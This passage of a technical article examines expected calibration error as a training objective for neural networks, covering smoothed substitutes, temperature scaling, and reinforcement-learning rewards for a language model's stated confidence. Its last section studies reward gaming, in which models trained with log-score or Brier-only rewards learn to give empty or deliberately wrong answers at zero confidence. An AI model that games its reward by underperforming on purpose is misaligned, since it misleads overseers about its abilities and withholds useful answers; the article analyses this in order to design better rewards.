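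When a prediction moves into another bin, the ECE can jump up or down. If we raise only the correct prediction at 0.75 in the original ten, the ECE is 0.095 when that prediction reaches the bin edge at 0.8 and 0.065 just beyond it. The gradient below the edge does not reflect this improvement.

These jumps are large because there are only ten photographs. With $n$ examples, a prediction that changes bins alters the ECE by at most $2/n$, and one that changes class alters it by at most $1/n$. But a larger dataset also has more predictions near the edges, so the total effect of the crossings does not shrink. Accuracy is the extreme case, since over a large population it changes smoothly with the weights, yet its computed gradient is zero. More data therefore does not make the computed gradient of the ECE match the true slope of the population's binned error.

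*No Free Efficiency* therefore uses the derivative only to explain how larger logit gaps affect a single overconfident bin, not to conclude that the total ECE must rise.

### Jumps in the true calibration error

The true calibration error also jumps, even though it uses no bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally common inputs, the first always labelled 0 and the second always labelled 1. The table shows what happens when a model moves its probabilities of label 1 apart, lowering it for the first input and raising it for the second.

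| Probabilities of label 1 | Accuracy | NLL | True calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.49 / 0.51 | 100% | 0.673 | 0.49 |
| 0.30 / 0.70 | 100% | 0.357 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 / 0.90 | 100% | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 0 / 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both inputs get the same forecast and half of the labels are 1, so the model is calibrated. In the second row, the forecasts differ, so each is compared with its own frequency, which is 0 or 1. Changing each prediction by 0.01 improves the model in every other respect but raises its calibration error from zero to 0.49. The error then falls steadily as the model becomes more certain. A model that starts at 0.50/0.50 must therefore pass through much higher calibration errors to reach the perfect forecasts, even though its NLL improves all the way.

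Binning moves this jump to the bin edges. If we use five equal bins for the probability of label 1, predictions of 0.41 and 0.59 both fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, and the ECE is still zero. At 0.39 and 0.61 they have left that bin, and the ECE is 0.39. Inside the bin, the gradient is the same for both predictions, so it doesn't push them apart.

Chidambaram and colleagues also prove exactly where the jumps occur. The true calibration error is continuous at a model only if the error equals the average distance between the model's predictions and the true probabilities given the input. A calibrated model that lacks some of the available information fails this condition. The constant forecaster in the town with the barometer has a calibration error of zero, but its forecasts are 0.4 away from the true probabilities every day. Changing its forecasts to 0.501 on low-pressure days and 0.499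 on the others would raise its calibration error to 0.399.

*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) reports a related result. For any $\epsilon > 0$, a model can be within distance $\epsilon$ of a perfectly calibrated one and still have a true calibration error of at least $1/2 - \epsilon$. The paper notes that this also makes the error hard to estimate from a finite sample. But if the observed frequency changes only gradually with the prediction, a small smooth calibration error guarantees a small true calibration error.

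With finitely many inputs, ECE can jump only where two of them share exactly the same prediction, which is extremely rare unless the predictions are deliberately equal. With continuous inputs, Chidambaram and colleagues construct a jump for a model in which no single predicted value has a positive probability. They also compared the binned ECE of pretrained image classifiers with a version that removes the jumps by adding random noise to the logits. The two were nearly identical on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the researchers suggest that the theoretical problems may be avoidable in practice. This is good evidence about measuring finished networks but weaker evidence about training, because a network that learns to lower its ECE can gain by giving different inputs the same prediction, which is where the jumps are.

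### Small batches

Networks learn from batches, often of around a hundred examples, because computing a gradient over the whole training set at every step would be too slow. This works for the NLL because it is an average over examples, so its gradient on a random batch is noisy but equals, on average, its gradient on the full dataset.

The ECE sums over the examples in each bin before taking the absolute value, so it is not an average over examples. If a bin looks overconfident by 0.1 in one batch and underconfident by 0.1 in another, the two errors cancel when we pool the batches, but the separate ECEs average 0.1. The average ECE over batches is therefore never lower than the ECE of the pooled data, and is usually higher.

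Suppose a bin is perfectly calibrated at 0.8, so that each prediction in it has an 80% chance of being right. The table shows the expected gap between accuracy and confidence due to chance alone.

| Predictions in the bin | Expected gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 |
| 8 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 |

Eight predictions per bin is realistic. Bohdal and colleagues, for instance, used batches of 128 and 15 bins, an average of about 8.5 predictions per bin. With eight, the bin looks underconfident in 50.3% of batches and overconfident in 49.7%, and each time the gradient moves all eight confidences at full strength, even though the bin is already calibrated.

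*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns that this upward bias in calibration error estimated from test data may differ between models. Subtracting an approximate bias can improve the estimate, but the paper calls its correction for the absolute-value version of the error a heuristic.

In training, the bias moves the minimum as well as adding noise. With a single prediction per bin, the ECE of the batch is the absolute error $|c - a|$, the improper score that rewarded exaggerated rain forecasts. Larger batches weaken the effect but don't remove it. For example, if eight predictions are each right 95% of the time and have confidence 0.95, the expected gap is 0.066. If their confidence is 1, the expected gap is only 0.050, because all eight are right in 66% of batches and the gap is then zero. Training on the ECE of such batches would reward overconfidence, even with new data at every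 step.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) states the general requirement that the batch gradient must, on average, equal the gradient over the whole dataset. A loss that takes the absolute value or length of an average violates this requirement, because the average of the absolute values differs from the absolute value of the average. The paper's comparison of methods lists two well-known smoothed versions of ECE that also fail it. For their own loss, which deals with data that differs from the training data, Dong, Jiang and Yang keep running estimates of each bin's averages across batches. Training was more stable than when they computed the loss separately on each batch, and calibration was better in most settings.

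### The number and position of the bins

Anyone who trains on ECE must choose the bins, and the choice can reverse the gradient. The ECE of the ten photographs is 0.06 with one bin, 0.10 with five and 0.15 with ten. The last value places a confidence on an edge, such as 0.70 or 0.90, in the lower bin. Placing it in the upper bin changes the ECE to 0.13. The two correct predictions at 0.90 are alone in the lower bin and look underconfident, so gradient descent raises their confidence. In the upper bin they are grouped with the mistake at 0.95, which makes the bin overconfident, so descent lowers their confidence.

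A model can also achieve a low ECE with one set of bins without becoming better calibrated in any useful sense. *Meta-Cal* (2021) gives an example with four predictions at confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.81, of which only the last is wrong. With a single bin, accuracy is 0.75 and mean confidence is 0.7275. A recalibration function that changes only the 0.81, to 0.9, raises the mean to 0.75 and reduces the ECE to zero, but it does so by making the wrong prediction more confident. The NLL worsens from 0.69 to 0.85, and with two bins divided at 0.75, the ECE after recalibration would be 0.35.

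*h-calibration* describes the problem as overfitting rather than non-differentiability. The NLL compares each prediction with its own label, whereas the ECE compares only averages within bins. Many different sets of predictions therefore have zero ECE for any given choice of bins, and most of them need not have a low error for other bins.

There is no choice of bins that avoids the difficulty on a small sample. With few bins, overstated and understated probabilities cancel, and with many bins, each contains too few cases. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, calculate the trade-off for two-class problems. If the true frequency changes at most $L$ times as fast as the prediction, the expected difference between the ECE with $M$ equal-width bins and the true calibration error is at most

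$$\frac{1 + L}{M} + \sqrt{\frac{2M \ln 2}{n}}$$

The first term is the effect of pooling different predictions, and the second is sampling noise. The best number of bins grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, and the bound then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. For $L = 1$ and 10,000 cases, the best choice is 49 bins, which gives a bound of 0.12. For a batch of 128, it is 11 bins, and the bound of 0.53 guarantees very little. Actual errors are usually much smaller than these worst-case figures. But pooling lowers the estimate and noise raises it, so one cannot say in general whether the ECE is too high or too low.

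### Training examples that the network has learned

Large batches and well-chosen bins would still not make the ECE of the training set a good objective, because networks often end up classifying almost all of their training examples correctly. If every prediction is right, every bin is underconfident and

$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \text{mean confidence}$$

The gradient then raises every confidence towards 1, as the gradient of the NLL does. In a two-class network with a confidence of 0.9997, the derivatives of the ECE and the NLL with respect to the logit gap are both about $-0.0003/n$. Adding the ECE to the loss at this stage provides no information about the 10% of new examples that the network might get wrong.

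Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023), in *ESD*, found the same gap between training and test ECE as Morosini and colleagues. They conclude that an extra calibration term mostly improves calibration on the training data, where little is left to improve. Bohdal and colleagues expected this problem and computed their calibration objective on separate validation data. Karandikar and colleagues reserve part of the training set for theirs. Separate data gives the calibration term more error to correct, but it doesn't change the form of the gradient or the bias from small batches.

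### Fitting a recalibrator on ECE

Recalibration avoids the problem of memorised examples because it uses data the network was not trained on. The appendix of *h-calibration* tests direct optimisation of the ECE in this setting. The experiment modifies DIAG, an existing recalibration method that normally minimises the NLL on held-out data, so that it minimises the ECE with equal-width bins instead. The modified method was applied to two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 and a WideResNet-32.

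Neither attempt significantly improved test ECE over that of the uncalibrated network. For the WideResNet, ECE fell noticeably on the data used for fitting but not on the test set, which is clear overfitting. For the ResNet, it stayed high on both. The paper suggests that binning prevented the optimiser from matching the confidences in each bin to the observed frequencies. This is consistent with the gradient ignoring movement between bins, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

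Two networks and one recalibration method are a narrow basis for a general rule, and simpler functions have given better results. Lindenmeyer and colleagues used a linear map that needs only six parameters for two classes, and it worked once they had stabilised the training. Nixon and colleagues tuned a single temperature on the ECE, which is easier still because one can find a good value by trying a range of them, without any gradient. A single parameter also has little capacity to overfit a particular set of bins.

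## Differentiable substitutes for ECE

Since 2018, researchers have proposed several losses that stand in for the ECE during training and avoid some of the problems with its gradient. They normally add such a loss to the NLL instead of using it alone:

$$\text{loss} = \text{NLL} + \lambda \times \text{calibration term}$$

A calibration term could not train a network by itself. An untrained network on CIFAR-100 gives each class a probability of about 1% and is right about 1% of the time, so it is already close to calibrated. The term also doesn't indicate which of the other 99 classes is right when a prediction is wrong, because it uses the label only to check whether the predicted class was correct. The NLL provides this information. The weight $\lambda$ must be chosen carefully, because Yoon and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily once $\lambda$ passed a value that varied with the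 method and the dataset.

### Comparing pairs of predictions

Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues, in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, replaced the bins with comparisons between pairs of predictions. Their maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), from 2018, is

$$\text{MMCE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} (a_i - c_i)(a_j - c_j)\, e^{-|c_i - c_j|/0.4}}$$

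where $c_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two confident mistakes increase the total, because both differences are negative and their product is positive. A mistake and a correct prediction with similar confidence partly cancel. The exponential is 1 for two predictions with equal confidence, 0.78 if they are 0.1 apart and 0.29 if they are 0.5 apart. It has no edges, so the MMCE changes smoothly as the confidences move.

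The averaged two-bin error (ATB) from an earlier section has the same form. The chance that a random boundary leaves two forecasts in the same bin is $1 - |c_i - c_j|$, and this takes the place of the exponential. For two-class forecasts, the argument that made the ATB truthful therefore carries over to the squared MMCE. Chance adds the same amount to its expected value whatever the forecasts are, so small batches do not reward exaggeration as they do with the ECE. (Kumar and colleagues train on the square root, for which this no longer holds exactly.)

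Two obstacles remain. The predicted class still changes abruptly, and the gradient does not account for this. Also, if the network classifies every training example correctly, raising its confidence lowers the MMCE, just as it lowers the NLL. Kumar and colleagues therefore reweighted each batch so that the correct and incorrect predictions had the same total weight. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained with the reweighted MMCE had an ECE of 1.2%, compared with 3.2% with the unweighted MMCE and 4.3% without the MMCE term.

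However, the reweighted version no longer measures calibration. If every prediction in a batch has the same confidence $c$, it equals $|1 - 2c|$, which is zero at $c = 0.5$ whatever the accuracy. It works more like a penalty on high confidence, and its usefulness depends on $\lambda$ being small enough for the NLL to counteract it.

### Soft bins

Karandikar and colleagues kept the bins but let each prediction belong partly to several of them. If $\xi_m$ is the centre of bin $m$, the share of a prediction with confidence $c$ that goes to that bin is

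$$u_m(c) = \frac{e^{-(c - \xi_m)^2/T}}{\sum_k e^{-(c - \xi_k)^2/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls the sharpness of the bins and is unrelated to temperature scaling. The size, accuracy and mean confidence of each bin become weighted sums with these shares as weights, and the rest of the ECE formula stays the same. As $T$ approaches zero, the soft bins become ordinary ones.

With five bins, almost all the weight of a prediction near the edge at 0.8 goes to the two bins on either side. The table gives the share that goes to the lower bin, 0.6–0.8.

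| Confidence | Ordinary bins | $T = 0.001$ | $T = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.79 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.81 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

In the example of the ten photographs, raising only the correct prediction at 0.75 made the ECE drop abruptly from 0.095 to 0.065 at the bin edge. With soft bins and $T = 0.001$, the error is 0.095 when the prediction is at 0.79, 0.075 at 0.80 and 0.066 at 0.81. The gradient now includes the benefit of changing bins, but it is very uneven. At 0.80 the slope is about 40 times as steep as that of the ordinary ECE just below the edge. A higher $T$ evens out the slope but pools predictions with quite different confidences, so $T$ has to be tuned. Yoon and colleagues found that results depended noticeably on the choice of $T$, and on the constant set to 0.4 in the MMCE.

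Karandikar and colleagues trained with a variant that compares each confidence with the accuracy of its bins, instead of comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. This stops overstated and understated confidences in a bin from cancelling out, but it also pulls all the confidences in a bin towards a single value, even if their differences are informative.

The best-known result for differentiable substitutes for ECE, from 2021, is an 82% reduction in ECE on CIFAR-100 with a 0.7% relative loss of accuracy. The table shows where this result comes from, using a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy and puts an equal number of predictions in each bin.

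| Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 78.7% | 9.10% | 5.36% |
| NLL + MMCE | 77.2% | 4.77% | 4.06% |
| Focal loss | 78.3% | 4.66% | 6.47% |
| Focal loss + soft-binned ECE | 78.6% | 2.30% | 5.16% |
| Focal loss + soft AvUC | 78.1% | 1.57% | 4.15% |

The focal loss multiplies the NLL of each example by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the true label, so examples that the network classifies correctly with high confidence contribute little to the loss. Replacing the NLL with the focal loss, without adding a calibration term, accounts for about half of the reduction in ECE.

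The 82% figure is from the last row, which doesn't use soft-binned ECE. Soft AvUC ("accuracy versus uncertainty") rewards low uncertainty on correct predictions and high uncertainty on wrong ones. Giving every prediction the same confidence would not minimise it, so it is closer to a measure of discriminating power than to the ECE.

### Smoothing the accuracy and tuning on held-out data

Bohdal and colleagues also smoothed the count of correct predictions. Their differentiable ECE (DECE) estimates the rank of the true class $y$ among the logits,

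$$R = 1 + \sum_{k \ne y} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau(z_k - z_y)}}$$

and counts a prediction as $\max(0,\, 2 - R)$ correct. If the true class has clearly the largest logit, its rank is 1 and the prediction counts fully. If one other logit is clearly larger, the rank is 2 and it counts as zero. At the scale they used, $\tau = 100$, the change is still very sharp. With two classes, a prediction counts as 0.88 correct if the true logit leads by 0.02 and as 0.12 correct if it trails by 0.02. The photograph that the classifier got wrong at a confidence of 0.52 trails by 0.08, so it counts as only 0.0003 correct. The smoothing therefore removes the jump in principle but affects only near-ties.

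The DECE's bins are soft in much the same way as Karandikar and colleagues' bins. If the square in Karandikar and colleagues' formula is expanded, $c^2$ cancels and leaves a softmax of a linear function of $c$, which is the form Bohdal and colleagues use.

Their more important idea was to use the DECE to tune label smoothing rather than add it to the network's own loss, which they worried would disturb a well-tuned training procedure. They trained the network on the NLL with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the true class from 1 to $1 - \omega + \omega/K$ and raises the target for every other class from 0 to $\omega/K$. After each training step, they calculated how a change in $\omega$ would have affected the DECE on separate validation data, and adjusted $\omega$ to reduce it. The best version had one $\omega$ per class.

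They also tried the alternatives, using a ResNet-18.

| Network's loss | Loss that tunes $\omega$ | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | none | 4.99% | 4.23% | 22.85% | 8.79% |
| NLL + DECE | none | 10.24% | 3.80% | 29.49% | 4.40% |
| NLL | NLL | 5.17% | 1.54% | 24.27% | 4.66% |
| NLL | MMCE | 5.30% | 37.69% | 23.94% | 26.14% |
| NLL | DECE | 5.17% | 1.37% | 24.04% | 3.43% |

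Adding the DECE directly to the NLL doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10 and hardly improved calibration. Using the DECE to tune label smoothing worked well, but on CIFAR-10 using the NLL worked almost as well. Most of the gain there came from tuning on held-out data rather than from the choice of loss.

The MMCE's failure fits the earlier calculation. Elsewhere in the paper, Bohdal and colleagues use the reweighted MMCE, which pulls confidences towards 0.5. If the networks in that row were underconfident, their average confidence was about 57% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100.

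With this method, training the ResNet-18 took about 10 hours instead of 2.8, and the network had less data to learn from because some was set aside for validation. The smaller training set probably explains part of the rise in the error rate, since retraining on all the data with the final values of $\omega$ reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 4.84%.

### Expected squared difference

Yoon and colleagues wanted a term without bins, kernels or anything else to tune. Consider all predictions with confidence up to some level $\alpha$. In a calibrated model, the number that are right should match the sum of their confidences, and this should hold for every $\alpha$. If $C$ is the confidence of a random prediction and $A$ is 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, the mismatch is

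$$d(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[C \le \alpha]\,(A - C)\big]$$

The expected squared difference (ESD) is the average of $d(\alpha)^2$, with $\alpha$ drawn from the model's confidences. It is zero only for a calibrated model.

Squaring an average over a small batch would overstate the error, so Yoon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the sampling variance. The result equals an average of products $(a_j - c_j)(a_k - c_k)$ over pairs of different predictions, with each pair weighted by the share of the other predictions that are at least as confident as both. The ESD therefore resembles the squared MMCE but leaves out the products that pair a prediction with itself. For a calibrated model, the expected ESD is zero at any batch size, unlike the expected ECE.

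The computed gradient still does not account for jumps in the loss, as with changes of bin in the ECE. Here the jumps occur when two predictions change places in the order of confidence, which switches the condition $C \le \alpha$ on or off. Yoon and colleagues argue that the batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, but their argument is valid only for a loss without such jumps.

Experiments by Yoon and colleagues are good evidence that small-batch bias is a more serious problem than the lack of a derivative at the bin edges. On CIFAR-10, the ESD lowered the ECE from 5.5% to about 3% with batches of 128, 256 or 512, and to 3.9% with batches of 64. When they added the plain ECE to the NLL on CIFAR-100, the ECE on test data fell from 22.4% to 14.6% with batches of 512, but only to 18.1% with 256 and 21.0% with 128. In their main comparison on CIFAR-100, also with batches of 512,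 the ESD reached 13.6%, the MMCE 13.9% and soft-binned ECE 14.7%. The plain ECE therefore did about as well as its smoothed replacements when batches were large.

### What remains after temperature scaling

Raw ECE is easy to reduce, because temperature scaling takes minutes and doesn't lower accuracy. A calibration term is worth the lost accuracy and extra tuning only if it reduces ECE more than temperature scaling does, or reduces it further when the two are combined. The table compares networks trained on the NLL alone with networks trained using one of the methods above. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. 20 Newsgroups is a set of news articles on 20 topics.

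| Method and dataset | ECE, NLL alone | ECE, with method | NLL alone, scaled | With method, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCE, CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| MMCE, 20 Newsgroups | 16.5% | 6.5% | 15.8% | 6.2% |
| Soft-binned ECE, ImageNet | 3.8% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| DECE-tuned smoothing, CIFAR-100 | 12.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| ESD, CIFAR-100 | 23.8% | 13.6% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| ESD, SNLI | 4.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

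Temperature scaling removes most of the difference. Kumar and colleagues include it in ten comparisons. Temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than the MMCE alone in seven of them. Using both beat temperature scaling alone, also in seven, usually by a small amount. The largest gain was on 20 Newsgroups, where scaling hardly helped the ordinary network. But Bohdal and colleagues scaled the same type of network on the same dataset and reduced its ECE from 17.0% to 2.9%, so a badly fitted temperature may explain that gain. When they compared their own method with the ordinary network, the ordinary network had the lower ECE after scaling in six of ten cases and the lower error rate in nine.

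An independent comparison was less favourable. In *Expert load matters*, Sangalli, Erdil and Konukoglu (2023) trained networks with several of these losses and applied temperature scaling to every network. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with the NLL and soft-binned ECE had an ECE of 3.85%, against 2.41% for the NLL alone. Soft-binned ECE was also worse on the other four datasets, three of them medical. The MMCE was slightly better than the NLL alone on CIFAR-100 and worse on the other four.

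Results on proper scores were more mixed. In the same CIFAR-100 experiment, soft-binned ECE improved the Brier score from 0.339 to 0.319 and accuracy from 75.7% to 77.6%. The calibration term seems to have made the network better at separating the classes but slightly worse calibrated. On the three medical datasets, however, the Brier score got worse, in one case from 0.461 to 0.529.

Kumar and colleagues' results show a similar effect on refinement. Their CIFAR-100 network trained with the MMCE had a much higher ECE than the temperature-scaled ordinary network (6.9% against 2.5%), but a slightly better NLL (1.24 against 1.26). In nine comparisons, the MMCE without scaling had the better NLL in six, mostly by a few hundredths, and tied in two. Its confidences also ranked the predictions better in at least one case, a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. With temperature scaling, 40% of the test images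 had a confidence above 0.99, and 0.43% of those predictions were wrong. With the MMCE, 72% had a confidence above 0.99, and 0.31% of those predictions were wrong.

If the lasting benefit is better refinement, it makes sense to optimise refinement directly and correct calibration afterwards with temperature scaling. Sangalli and colleagues did something close to this. They considered a network that passes its least confident cases to a human expert, and added a loss that rewards high accuracy on the remaining cases, for every possible share passed on. This objective depends only on whether confidence is higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. After temperature scaling, some version of their loss had the best Brier score on each of the five datasets, although the loss was not designed to improve calibration. They were testing their own method and took many of the settings for competing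 methods from earlier papers, so the margin may overstate its advantage.

### Data that differs from the training data

Bohdal and colleagues argue for calibrating a model during training because nobody can refit its temperature once it is on a user's device. But a temperature fitted before release is part of the model, so this argument applies only if the data changes afterwards.

Karandikar and colleagues tested networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR images. Networks trained with calibration terms or the focal loss had lower ECE than networks trained on the NLL and then scaled. The best combination was the focal loss with the MMCE, although it had been worse than their own methods on clean images. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the test and also scaled the networks trained with calibration terms, most of the advantage disappeared, and only the ESD remained marginally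 better than the NLL.

Using corrupted images for tuning or training reduced calibration error much more than changing the loss did. When Bohdal and colleagues tuned label smoothing on corrupted validation images, the average ECE on types of corruption held out from tuning fell from 13.8% to 9.4%. When they trained the networks on corrupted images, the ECE was 3.1% with fixed label smoothing, 4.0% with the focal loss and 2.8% with their own method.

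### Soft ECE for fitting recalibrators

These losses suit recalibration better than network training, because the recalibrator is fitted on held-out data and the network has already learned to tell the classes apart. Karandikar and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising soft-binned ECE instead of the NLL, and reported consistently lower calibration error.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, go further and argue that the NLL is the wrong target for recalibration. Their method, SMART, gives each input its own temperature, which a 49-parameter network calculates from the margin, the gap between the two largest logits. When they fitted this network on the NLL for an ImageNet model, the NLL fell throughout the 80 epochs, but the ECE began to rise after epoch 30 and ended 8% higher than at that epoch.

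Choosing the temperature that minimises NLL can increase calibration error, even with unlimited data. Suppose half of a two-class model's predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and are always right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.80 and are right 78% of the time. A temperature of 0.83 minimises the NLL and raises the confidences to 0.97 and 0.84. The NLL falls from 0.290 to 0.284, but the true calibration error rises from 0.035 to 0.045.

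All of the improvement in the NLL comes from its calibration term, so the two measures of calibration weight the errors differently. One temperature cannot correct both groups, but a recalibrator that adjusted each group separately would minimise both measures. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than that of Guo, Tao and colleagues: fitting a recalibrator on the NLL can be a mistake if the recalibrator is too simple to remove all the miscalibration and the goal is a low ECE. Their proof shows only that a step which lowers the NLL can raise a lower bound on the smooth calibration error, not that the error itself must rise.

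Their replacement is soft-binned ECE with the absolute gap $|g|$ in each bin changed to $\sqrt{g^2 + \delta^2}$, where $\delta = 0.001$. The gradient then shrinks to zero as the gap closes, which avoids the overshooting that fixed-size steps cause. The table gives the ECE on ImageNet after fitting either a single temperature or SMART with different objectives.

| Recalibrator and network | NLL | Brier score | Soft ECE | Smoothed soft ECE |
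|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single temperature, ResNet-50 | 2.04% | 2.31% | 3.16% | 2.12% |
| Single temperature, vision transformer | 3.73% | 3.11% | 3.10% | 3.08% |
| SMART, ResNet-50 | 0.93% | 1.38% | 0.65% | 0.52% |
| SMART, vision transformer | 3.62% | 0.80% | 0.89% | 0.48% |

With a single temperature, soft ECE did worse than the NLL on one network and modestly better on the other, which doesn't support the consistent advantage that Karandikar and colleagues found. The large gains come from combining soft ECE with the more flexible recalibrator. Even with that recalibrator, the Brier score, which is also a proper score, did slightly better than ordinary soft ECE on the vision transformer, so the NLL's poor result on that network is not a failure of proper scores in general.

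SMART also makes the choice of training loss matter less. For ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered the ECE from 17.5% to 1.0% after training on the NLL, from 15.3% to 0.9% with the MMCE added, and from 5.2% to 0.6% with the focal loss.

These improvements are all in the quantity that SMART minimises, or something very close to it, and a low ECE can also come from discarding information. With two classes, a temperature equal to the margin divided by $\ln(p/(1-p))$ gives every prediction the same confidence $p$. Setting $p$ to the accuracy reproduces mean replacement, and a network that calculates the temperature from the margin can learn this rule. There is no evidence that SMART did so on ImageNet, but an objective based on ECE would not penalise it.

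## Rewarding language models for the confidence they state

A language model can state its confidence in words, for example by writing "90%" after an answer. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train models to do this well. The model writes several responses to a question, a program checks the answers and gives each response a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more probable. Training uses the value of the reward but not its derivative, so the misleading gradient of the ECE no longer matters.

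The ECE is still a poor reward because it scores a whole batch of answers at once. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to the same question, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. If every response received the ECE of the batch as its reward, every reward would equal the average and the model would have nothing to learn from. Rewarding each response for its effect on the ECE could favour mistakes. Suppose ten answers have a confidence of 0.7 and eight are right, so the bin is underconfident by 0.1. Removing one of the two wrong answers would widen the gap to 0.19, so each wrong answer would be rewarded for improving calibration.

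Uninformative confidences can minimise the ECE. A model that writes its own answers can also easily reach an ECE of zero by answering every question wrongly with a confidence of 0. Proper scores solve the first problem because they can score each answer separately, but they solve the second only when combined with a reward for correct answers.

### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the model one point for a correct answer and subtract a Brier penalty for the confidence it states. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

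$$R = a - (c - a)^2$$

(The penalty is half of Brier's original score.) They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The point for correctness does not depend on $c$, so the best confidence is the one that minimises the expected Brier penalty, which is $c = p$. The penalty is then $(1-p)^2$ with probability $p$ and $p^2$ with probability $1-p$, which averages $p(1-p)$. The expected reward is therefore

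$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.64 on average, and one that is 50% likely earns 0.25. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true probability that it is right.

Without the point for correctness, the expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. A model can reach 0 more easily than 1, by giving an answer it knows is wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy, Brier score and ECE all fell to zero.

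### Why the log score can reward wrong answers

With the log score in place of the Brier penalty, a right answer earns $1 + \ln c$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-c)$. If the model states its true probability, the expected reward is

$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) = p - h(p)$$

where $h$ is the two-class entropy.

| Probability of being right | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, log |
|---|---|---|
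| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Under the log score, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative expected reward, while an answer that is certainly wrong gets a reward of 0 if the model states a confidence of 0. A model whose best answer is 60% likely to be right would therefore get a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

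This doesn't contradict the log score being strictly proper, because properness concerns the forecast for a given event, not the choice of event. In ordinary training the data determine what the model must predict, but here the model also generates the answer whose correctness it predicts. The log-likelihood is higher for answers whose correctness is easier to predict, including answers that are certain to be wrong.

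Damani and colleagues prove which confidence scores ensure that answers more likely to be right get a higher reward. If the probability $p$ of a right answer rises slightly, a few wrong answers become right, and each changes the reward by the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers at that confidence. The reward therefore always rises with $p$ only if a right answer gets more than a wrong one with the same confidence. At a confidence of 0.01, the Brier version gives 0.02 for a right answer and almost exactly 0 for a wrong one. The log version fails the condition, giving −3.61 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one. A larger fixed reward for correctness can't fully solve this, because the log penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0.

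Clipping, which treats extreme confidences as slightly less extreme, does set a limit. If every confidence is clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999, a correctness reward of $\ln 999$, about 6.9, is enough.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, extend the theory to correctness rewards that vary with confidence. One of their rewards gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. Like the log score, it penalises confident mistakes without limit, but it never makes a deliberate mistake worthwhile.

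### Do models find the shortcut?

Damani and colleagues first tested the log reward on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and was asked to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. With the log reward, it gave the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, so its accuracy was zero and its ECE was perfect. With the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

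The log reward did much less harm on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. A seven-billion-parameter model reached 59.5% accuracy with the log reward and 62.1% with the Brier reward, and showed no sign of having learned to give wrong answers deliberately.

Tan and colleagues did find deliberate mistakes on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with several rewards. When the model's probability of being right is below the value in the table's second column, an answer that is sure to be wrong earns more reward on average.

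| Reward | Threshold | Accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | none | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness, Brier penalty | none | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, double Brier penalty | 0.50 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
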